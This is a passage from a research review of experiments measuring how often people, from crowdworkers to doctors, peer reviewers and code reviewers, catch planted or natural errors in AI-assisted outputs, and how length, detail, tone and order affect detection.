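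These shares only approximate detection rates. A writer might dismiss a false suggestion because it sounds clumsy, so participants may have recognised fewer than 23.4% as false. Laban and colleagues don't report what share of accurate suggestions people dismissed, so some of the improvement could come from rejecting more suggestions of every kind. The email without tools also came first, so participants may have noticed by the second email that the AI was unreliable.

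The experiment remains useful because it shows how people treat a plausible claim about an unfamiliar subject when they can accept it with one click. It does not measure how often current models err, and these models make fewer factual mistakes than those of 2023.

### Wrong figures from company reports

By far the largest of these experiments used a simpler task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants saw a table of a company's greenhouse gas emissions and a statement giving the value for one year and one category, "according to the AI". They had to say whether the value was correct. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites this experiment as evidence on how people respond to AI mistakes.

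At this stage the researchers wrote the statements themselves, without AI, and modelled the errors on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. This gave them full control over the errors while keeping the kinds of error realistic.

Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four had a wrong value and three had a correct one. How often people caught an error depended heavily on its kind:

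| What was wrong with the value | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled, for example with two digits swapped | 82% |
| In the table, but for the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| In the table, but ruled out by the definitions | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds just by comparing carefully, since the right number was on the screen. To catch the last kind, they had to apply a rule about what counts as a valid figure. Although the rules were at the bottom of every screen, more than two-thirds of people accepted the value. The salt error in the bread recipe is similar.

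People can also reject a correct value because they don't understand a rule. One of the three correct statements was about a BlackBerry table, and judging it required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. With so few tables, though, the rates in this experiment reflect the particular tables as much as the general kinds of error. A different table with a rule-based error might have given a rate well above or below 31%.

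Overall accuracy was 66% to 68%, depending on the instructions. A person who rejected every value would have scored 57%, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Participants spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones (54 seconds compared with 55), so there is no sign that the errors made them pause.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to object. Half of the participants had to correct each value they marked as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply corrections objected less often, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. This looks more like a higher threshold for objecting than the loss of engagement the researchers describe. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work, 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. An experimenter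 who asks raters to explain or correct every error should therefore expect a lower detection rate than one who asks only for a verdict, even if the raters are equally able.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more errors, and those with a less favourable view raised more false alarms but were more accurate overall. Part of that advantage may come from the high share of errors in the task, where four values in seven were wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, the same readiness to object could easily make a person less accurate.

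Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. The researchers suggest that people were already trying, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. For the rule-based error, trying harder may not help someone who has misunderstood the rule.

The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without an AI suggestion, so it can't separate errors people accepted because the AI proposed them from errors they would have made anyway. Checking one number against one table is also much easier than checking a procedure, where a person has to decide which of many statements to verify.

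### After people learn that an AI makes mistakes

Errors at the start of an experiment could make people warier of later outputs. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three values either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. However, participants got no feedback on the first three, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become suspicious.

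People do respond to errors when they know about them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The researchers arranged for one, three or five of the attempts to fail, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants saw the result of every attempt and then a summary with the error rate, so they did not have to detect the errors themselves. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded.

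The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more.

Bids fell by only $0.06, much less than the $0.20 that the tool's record would justify. A chance to use the tool would be worth $0.45 on average if it kept succeeding nine times out of ten, and $0.25 if it succeeded five times out of ten. People who had seen one failure bid far less than the tool seemed to be worth, while those who had seen five bid only slightly below its apparent worth. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own ability.

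This suggests that researchers who plant errors in a test need to be careful about feedback. If raters learn after each procedure whether they missed an error, as airport screeners do, the error rate in the experiment may affect how much they trust the AI on the next procedure. Without feedback, raters may keep trusting an AI whose mistakes they haven't noticed, which is probably closer to what happens when people use an AI on their own.

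## How often experts catch errors planted in their own field

Knowledge of a subject should help most with errors that people can't catch by careful reading alone. Only 31% of Beck and colleagues' participants caught a wrong figure when they had to apply a definition to notice it, and people who use such definitions every day would presumably do better. Researchers have tested journal reviewers, laboratory scientists, doctors and teachers on errors in their own kind of work. When researchers gave the same test to people with more and less experience, those with more did better, but in most of these experiments the experts still missed more than half of the errors.

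### Reviewers of medical papers

Scientific journals usually ask specialists to look for faults in a paper before publishing it. Schroter and colleagues tested how well they do this in a 2008 study of reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about the failings of scientific publishing, the researchers took three papers that a journal had already accepted, added nine major and five minor errors, and sent them to more than 600 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper. On average, they reported 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or 29% to 33%.

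Some reviewers were much better or more thorough than others. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation in the number of errors reported was 1.9, compared with about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of reporting each error. An editor who relies on two or three reviewers therefore depends a good deal on which ones agree to review.

Nine major errors is a lot for one paper, and reviewers may have noticed some that they didn't report, since a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may recommend rejection without listing the rest. That explanation is less convincing for another experiment, in which reviewers received an invented manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, which is one of the most serious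 faults a paper can have.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, in which journals offered training through workshops, self-teaching packages, mentoring or feedback from editors. Overall, the training had no effect on the quality of the reviews, although the results varied considerably between trials and the estimate is imprecise. Editors' ratings of a review also differ from a count of the planted errors it caught, so training could improve one without the other.

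The *BMJ* ran one of those four trials. Its reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on each manuscript with training and 109 minutes without it. That is far longer than the participants in the previous experiments had, but a medical paper also contains far more to check than a six-step plan.

A checklist may help more than general training. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a teaching trial with junior doctors. Researchers planted ten errors in each of five published neurology papers by breaking reporting guidelines, which list what each type of paper has to contain. A reviewer with the guideline open can look for each item and notice any that are missing. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a trial in which an additional review based on such guidelines may have improved papers slightly,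 though the result was not conclusive.

### Scientists looking for the mistake in a protocol

A laboratory protocol gives the quantities, temperatures and order of steps for a procedure. AI developers use protocols with planted errors to test how well their models understand laboratory work, and they have given some of the same questions to scientists for comparison.

One of these tests is ProtocolQA. According to *LABBench2* (2026), specialists write questions for the newer version by changing something in a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The question then describes the bad result and asks which error would have caused it. A similar question about baking bread would be, "The loaf came out dense and unpleasantly salty. What is wrong with the recipe?"

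OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to answer an open-ended version of the original ProtocolQA, which uses common published protocols. The median scientist scored 42%, and their consensus scored 54%, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a report on two of the company's models. Each question described what went wrong, so the scientists knew that the protocol contained an error and had a hint for finding it.

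A scientist who reads a protocol before using it has no such warning and would probably notice fewer of these errors. But the scoring may be harsh, since many faults can produce the same symptom. A dense loaf, for example, could mean old yeast, a cold kitchen or too much salt. A scientist who names a plausible cause other than the planted one gets no credit, although the suggestion might be sensible in a real laboratory.

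"Their own field" is also a loose description of what these scientists were reading. A biologist may have used one technique every week for ten years and never tried another. The consensus scored 12 points above the median, which suggests that the scientists knew somewhat different things, but their combined knowledge still left nearly half of the questions unanswered.

BioLP-bench is a similar test. Its author planted a critical mistake in each protocol, and the solver has to find the step responsible, according to *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026). *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds that the protocols also contain harmless changes, which the solver should ignore. In a bread recipe, the planted error might be 17 g of salt and a harmless change might be a larger mixing bowl. Without the harmless changes, a solver could do well by picking whichever step looks rewritten. Again, solvers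 know from the task that there is an error to find. The human scores came from graduate students, so comparing them with the ProtocolQA scientists' scores would mix up the difficulty of the tests with the experience of the people who took them.

Neither test includes error-free protocols as controls, so nobody knows how often the same scientists would find fault with a correct protocol. The biologists who reviewed planted errors for *LabCompiler* could see where each error was, so their reviews don't show this either.

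### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers usually plant the error in an AI's recommendation and then check the doctor's diagnosis. This shows whether the error harmed the diagnosis, but it measures detection only indirectly, because a doctor who never reads the recommendation can reach the right diagnosis without catching the error.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the diagnosis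 and the reasoning.

Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered a partly flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, so if the other half did no harm, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the flawed advice.

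This gap doesn't measure how much bad advice misled the doctors, because the comparison group had good advice. Some doctors in the flawed group may have failed on a case because they couldn't solve it without correct advice. Separating the two effects requires a group without AI, or an answer from each doctor before they see the AI's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that had such a baseline. Incorrect AI recommendations reduced their diagnostic accuracy significantly below it, so wrong advice does some harm beyond the lack of good advice.

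The clearest evidence on the effect of experience comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

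| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the least experienced when the AI's suggestions were correct, but nearly 26 points more accurate when the suggestions were wrong. An employer who tested radiologists only with correct suggestions would therefore see little benefit from experience. Even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The study had no group without suggestions, so the drop in accuracy from correct to wrong suggestions again combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have made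 the radiologists trust the AI more than they would at work.

### Knowing the answer and giving it up

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that looks up medical sources and cites them, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and gave a final answer of their own. Comparing the first and final answers can separate physicians who didn't know the correct answer from those who gave it at first and then abandoned it. CORA's errors occurred naturally, but the method would work just as well with planted ones.

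The published counts make it possible to follow what happened in the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong:

| Before seeing CORA's wrong answer | Afterwards | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Still right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | 17 |
| Wrong | Still wrong | 44 |

Physicians had the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases (52%) before they saw the AI's answer, and in 31 (34%) afterward. Of the 61 final answers that were wrong, 44 came from physicians who had already been wrong, mainly because they lacked the knowledge. The other 17 came from physicians who changed a right answer after seeing the AI's.

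The 52% is well below the 71% that the same physicians scored across all 736 decisions. CORA tended to fail on questions that people also found hard, so the physicians did worst where checking was most needed. A researcher who plants errors at random across easy and hard procedures could miss this and overestimate how much protection experts give.

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they saw no support. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so this does not prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to read a source as supporting the AI. But a supporting source is an ordinary reason to change one's mind, and experts who check references carefully could be misled by one.

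*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A follow-up to the Pakistani trial had more success with warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models.

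That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light pointed doctors towards doubtful recommendations, so part of the task resembled a search for errors they had been warned about. The improvement suggests that some doctors knew enough to do better once they had a reason to look. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure, because the same doctors received both.

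### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The task needed almost no specialist knowledge. The exercise had five parts, and a list stated whether each was correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the given mark was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the given mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system.

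The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. The distance is 3 if a teacher leaves the 5 unchanged and 0 if the teacher fully corrects it.

| Mark already on the exercise | Average distance, attributed to a colleague | Average distance, attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

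With the harsh mark, the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points after adjustment for teachers' characteristics, which Goulas and colleagues describe as a 22% increase. Without adjustment, the difference is 0.2 points, or about 14%. With the lenient mark, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

The larger result is that much of the error remained under either label. Although teachers were given the number of right answers, their marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark on average. These averages can't be turned into a detection rate, since an average of 1.5 could mean that half of the teachers corrected the mark completely and half left it alone, or that everyone moved it halfway. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark, meaning they started from it and moved too little.

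Some teachers may have seen the error and decided against a full correction. A teacher who thinks a 2 would discourage a student might give a 4 on purpose, which could explain why lenient marks were further from the fair mark. Teachers also had little reason to think for long, because completing the survey earned a charity €0.50 and no real student's mark depended on it. No one marked the same exercise without a suggested mark, so the study did not measure how far teachers normally depart from the count.

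The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero for older teachers and for science and mathematics teachers. The result for teachers confident with technology gives some reason to doubt that technical confidence makes people better supervisors of AI, but the estimates for some groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences.

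They attribute the deference mainly to perceived ability, which they calculate accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other results. Teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, so they can't have followed it more simply because they had greater confidence in it. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit that choice. They were slightly unwilling to allow AI grading in general, so people can evidently leave an AI's mark in place without thinking highly of AI.

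### Experts who had already made up their minds

The experiment in *EduPanel* gave experts more protection against anchoring. Twelve people with teaching experience in Taiwan watched 12 teaching videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores instead of copying them, but not that some scores were deliberately false.

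The researchers altered 34 scores by at least two points, then excluded eight where the experts had no clear consensus or where recognising the error required knowledge from outside the video. The experts caught 44% of the remaining 26. They had already scored the same videos and had everything they needed to check the AI, so ignorance of the subject is a poor explanation for the 56% they missed.

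Experts caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of scores that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four, which on this scale means a 5 in place of a 1 or the reverse. They may not have counted some two-point differences as errors, because they agreed only moderately with one another in the first round and may have known that colleagues often differ by a point or two. Errors planted in a recipe or a repair manual leave less room for opinion.

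They also caught more scores that were too generous (51%) than too harsh (40%). This fits with the Greek teachers, who deferred more to an AI's marks when they were harsh, but there were only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones, and the two kinds may have differed in size.

One of the videos contained an error that nobody had planted. The narrator, explaining how cells divide to form eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied in the first phase of division, when it is copied before division begins. The AI found the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched alone, although one wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts were judging factual accuracy, but they knew about teaching and not necessarily about biology.

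### Knowledge, time, instructions and trust

| Experts | What they knew about possible errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* reviewers | Finding faults was their job | Reported 29% to 33% of major planted errors |
| Scientists taking ProtocolQA | There was an error, and what it had caused | Median score of 42% |
| Teaching experts in *EduPanel* | The AI could be wrong | Caught 44% of planted errors |
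| Very experienced radiologists | The suggestions came from a new AI product | Rated 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
| Dermatology physicians | They had to judge the AI's sources | Right in 34% of decisions when the AI was wrong |

The similarity of these figures is weak evidence about how the professions compare, because researchers avoid errors that everyone or nobody would catch, so results tend to fall in the middle. The figures also overlap with those for untrained participants, but those participants checked emails and tables, not medical papers. Measuring the value of expertise requires giving both groups the same errors. The mammogram study comes closest to this, and its most experienced readers did more than twice as well as its least experienced.

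Lack of knowledge is the most likely reason scientists missed errors in ProtocolQA, where they knew they were looking for one, and it accounts for most of the physicians' failures with CORA. But experts also accepted many errors, or corrected them only partly, in the Greek experiment and *EduPanel*, where the researchers had removed most of the need for specialist knowledge.

The effect of limited time is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the time available. The *BMJ* reviewers took almost two hours and reported less than a third of the major errors, while the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The effort a check requires may matter more than the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify independently, and that non-specialists and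 junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong output.

General instructions to be careful have had mixed results. The experts in *EduPanel* had one and missed more than half of the errors, and the doctors in Pakistan had a whole course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a study of non-experts, 93% of participants warned about AI mistakes said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. These figures are self-reported, however, and include people who noticed only a few errors. The case-by-case traffic lights measurably improved doctors' work, perhaps because they showed doctors where to focus their effort.

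Trust in AI seems to explain only a small part of why experts miss planted errors. The Greek experiment is the only one of these that varied the source at random. Teachers there left an error of 1.4 points in place when the mark came from a colleague, and the AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points, so most of the error they left had nothing to do with AI. People stay close to a figure that is already in front of them, and professional experience may not prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience received listings with manipulated prices. The asking price influenced them as strongly as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Asking experts whether an AI's answer swayed them is therefore a poor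 substitute for planting an error and seeing what they do.

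## Why detection fails when outputs are long and full of detail

One likely reason the *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the planted errors is that a medical paper contains more than anyone can check in two hours. AI-written procedures can have the same problem, since a language model can easily add another page of quantities, warnings and alternatives.

Length and density can each make checking harder. Length is the number of words in a text, and *density* is the number of separately checkable details in a given length of text. Opening a bread recipe with 400 words about the author's grandmother adds reading time but gives a rater little to check. A small table of flour weights, water temperatures and baking times for four sizes of loaf is short, but it takes time to check because it is dense.

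### Too little time to check everything

Suppose a procedure has 40 checkable details, one of which is wrong. A rater has time to check ten of them, and notices a wrong detail 80% of the time when checking it. The chance of catching the error is

10/40 × 0.8 = 0.2

This rater misses the error in four out of five flawed procedures, even though they recognize four out of five of the errors they check.

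The calculation assumes that the error is equally likely to be in any of the 40 details, that the rater's choice of what to check is independent of where the error is, and that the 80% applies equally to every detail. A baker who checks the salt and the yeast first will do better than 20% if errors tend to be there. A rater who starts at the top and stops when time runs out will catch 80% of errors in the first ten details and none in the other 30.

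Extra words leave a rater less time for checking, even if they add nothing to check. Suppose a rater has 9 minutes and 20 seconds, reads 250 words a minute, and takes 44 seconds per check, the average in Laban and colleagues' experiment with travel emails.

| Version of the procedure | Words | Details | Checks completed | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
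| Padded | 1,000 | 40 | 7 | 14% |
| Denser | 500 | 80 | 10 | 10% |
| Twice as long, equally dense | 1,000 | 80 | 7 | 7% |

Extra details reduce detection more than extra words do here, because checking is much slower than reading. Padding matters more when the time limit is tighter. A rater with four minutes could read the original and check two details, but would spend all four minutes reading the padded version.

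Code review provides large-scale evidence that attention thins out in this way. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which can alter many files and which colleagues review before accepting. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%, so ten additional files lowered them by about 60%. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers divided a fixed amount of attention evenly among the files, since going from ten files to 20 would halve each file's share.

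Reviewers can comment on a file without catching its errors, however, and the same data show a less regular pattern for the bugs they missed. Rahman and colleagues counted how often programmers soon had to change a file again as part of a bug fix. The rate was over 60% for requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten and over 59% for those with more than 20. If a shortage of attention were the only cause, the rate would climb steadily with size. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Programmers may also use small requests to patch code that was already troublesome. The overall association between size and bugs was weak, and the later fixes can't be converted into a detection rate because nobody knows how many bugs each file contained before the review.

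### False alarms add up

A rater who did have time to check all 40 details would face a different problem. Suppose the rater wrongly objects to a correct detail only 2% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a clean procedure with 40 details is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55

With ten details it would be 18%. The rater is equally careful in both cases but has more chances to object by mistake with the longer procedure.

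This calculation assumes that false alarms on different details are independent. In practice, they probably cluster, because a rater who misunderstands baker's percentages may object to the salt, the water and the yeast in the same recipe. Clustering leaves more clean procedures without a false alarm. If raters wrongly flag 2% of details, the share of clean procedures affected could range from 2%, if a rater who objects to one detail always objects to all 40, to 80%, if no clean procedure ever draws more than one false alarm.

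False alarms also make the verdict on the whole procedure less informative. Under the same assumptions, the rater would object to something in 91% of flawed procedures and 55% of clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. For a single detail, with an 80% chance of noticing an error and a 2% false-alarm rate, d′ is about 2.9. Rejection of a whole procedure is therefore much weaker evidence of an error than an objection to a single detail, even though the rater judges each salt quantity or oven temperature as well as before.

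Raters may respond by objecting less. Suppose an employer tolerates false alarms on no more than 10% of clean procedures. If each procedure has 40 details, the rater must cut the false-alarm rate per detail from 2% to about 0.26%. If d′ for a single detail stays at 2.9, this higher threshold for objecting lowers the chance of noticing an error from 80% to about 54%, even though the rater still checks every detail.

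There is some experimental evidence that smaller batches produce fewer false alarms. For *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in a simple computer game. Half received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. The group with two requests reported fewer problems that weren't real but did not find more of the defects. They also looked up more of the surrounding code, which may be how they avoided false alarms. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in detection.

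Nobody seems to have tested whether raters become more reluctant to object as texts get longer. Beck and colleagues' participants objected less often when each objection required a correction, so people can evidently become more reluctant when objecting takes more work.

### Errors that show only when steps are compared

A rater who checks each detail separately will miss some errors. For example, a bread recipe might start with 500 g of flour. Step 3 cooks 50 g of the flour with water into a paste, and step 11 mixes the paste with "the remaining 500 g of flour". Both steps look reasonable, and only somebody who remembers step 3 while reading step 11 will notice that 450 g should remain.

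The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of details. Ten details can form 45 pairs, and 40 details can form 780. Raters don't need to compare every pair, since most have nothing to do with each other, but they do need to have both halves of the contradiction in mind. If a rater remembers ten of the 40 details at random, the chance that both halves are among them is

10/40 × 9/39 = 0.058

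If the rater has an 80% chance of noticing the contradiction once both details are in mind, they catch it about 5% of the time, compared with 20% for an error in a single detail.

Research on code review supports the idea that memory is the limit on detection. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues, in which reviewers with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over several places in the code. Working memory made little difference for other kinds of defect.

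In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) studied distant contradictions in stories. They used a language model to pick a fact from a story's first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, so that the ending contradicted the beginning. Human checkers accepted about 70% of the results. The AI models of early 2025 struggled on a set of these stories and unaltered controls that averaged 731 words. On a second set that averaged 2,703 words, almost all of the models did little better than guessing.

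This is only weak evidence about human raters. The second set consisted entirely of fairy tales, so it differed from the first in more than length, and a language model doesn't forget the beginning of a text the way a person does. Ahuja and colleagues also tested nine English students, but only on the shorter stories. The researchers had kept those stories under 1,200 words to limit the work of the people checking them.

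A natural error from October 2026 spread across manuscripts. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Someone who trusted the construction would have had no reason to object, even after checking the rest of a dependent manuscript line by line.

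OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the collection, but nobody knows how many errors it contained, so that figure is neither an error rate nor a detection rate. The case also doesn't show that length makes errors harder to find, since this one came to light within a day.

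### Length, citations and a confident tone

Raters who can't check everything may judge a text by features they can see at a glance. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three evaluators assess chatbot answers in three rounds, then had two analysts look for patterns in the assessments. They concluded that the evaluators relied on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. Asked about the rights of bus passengers after a delay, for example, Google's Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's Le Chat wrote 386. The extra words didn't bring a matching gain in quality, but evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when some of the references were irrelevant or inaccessible.

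In another example, the question concerned changes made by a UNESCO charter that did not exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported this, although they knew the purpose of the study.

The study is more useful for suggesting how raters go wrong than for measuring how often. All participants belonged to the researchers' own team, and the analysts inferred the evaluators' reasons from their scores and comments. The researchers did not compare long and short versions of the same answer, but Oliveira and colleagues cite a separate study by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer answers increased people's trust even when they were less accurate.

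In an older experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed several language models to write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers carefully marked a sample themselves for comparison. The table shows the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

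| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No particular style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in assertive answers about a tenth as often as the researchers did, but more than half as often in cautious answers. Whether the language was simple or complex made much less difference, with crowdworkers marking between a fifth and a quarter as many errors as the researchers in both cases.

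Tone may not explain the whole difference. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, so crowdworkers had less to check. The researchers marked at most about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are uncertain, and the researchers and crowdworkers did not mark exactly the same set of answers. The percentages therefore can't be converted into detection rates, as they could be if the errors had been planted.

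Crowdworkers also had little time. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each answer and check the facts on Wikipedia or Google. A confident tone may be one of the few things a person can assess that quickly.

In a separate analysis, Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive, but crowdworkers marked more factual errors in very short and long answers than in those between. People may therefore prefer longer answers overall and still notice some of the extra mistakes. Detail can also mislead AI judges. Models treated specificity as rigour when choosing between research plans.

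### Tiredness and the order of reading

A rater with enough time may still pay less attention towards the end. Fregnan and colleagues tested this by planting two bugs in a change to an online shop's software that spanned five files of 44 to 63 lines each. One bug denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, and the other doubled the delivery charge for British orders. One bug was in the first file and the other in the last, in random order for each participant. Everyone reviewed the same amount of code with the same two bugs, so only the bugs' positions differed. The 106 participants did not know that bugs had been planted.

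| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| No discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Double delivery charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the discount bug, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 43. For the delivery bug, it is 9 points, with an interval from −10 to 28, so chance could explain it. The intervals overlap substantially, so the experiment doesn't show that position matters for one kind of bug but not the other.

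Tiredness could explain the discount result, but so could the shorter time participants spent on the last file, which was on screen for an average of 6.1 minutes, compared with 8.6 for the first. The researchers adjusted for the total time each person spent on the review, but not for the time spent on the file with the bug. Most participants were unaware of any effect, with more than 70% saying that the position of the bugs had not affected them.

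The pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied show a similar but much smaller pattern. Files in first position later appeared in bug fixes 56.7% of the time, and files in 30th position 61.5%. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so files near the end may differ from earlier files in other ways.

Evidence of fatigue over longer periods is weaker. The evaluators and analysts in the study by Oliveira and colleagues reported an overwhelming mental load, and the researchers thought the evaluators became more tolerant of speculation as the study went on. But the questions and scoring forms also changed from round to round, so the study can't show that tiredness made the evaluators more tolerant.

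### Experiments that vary length

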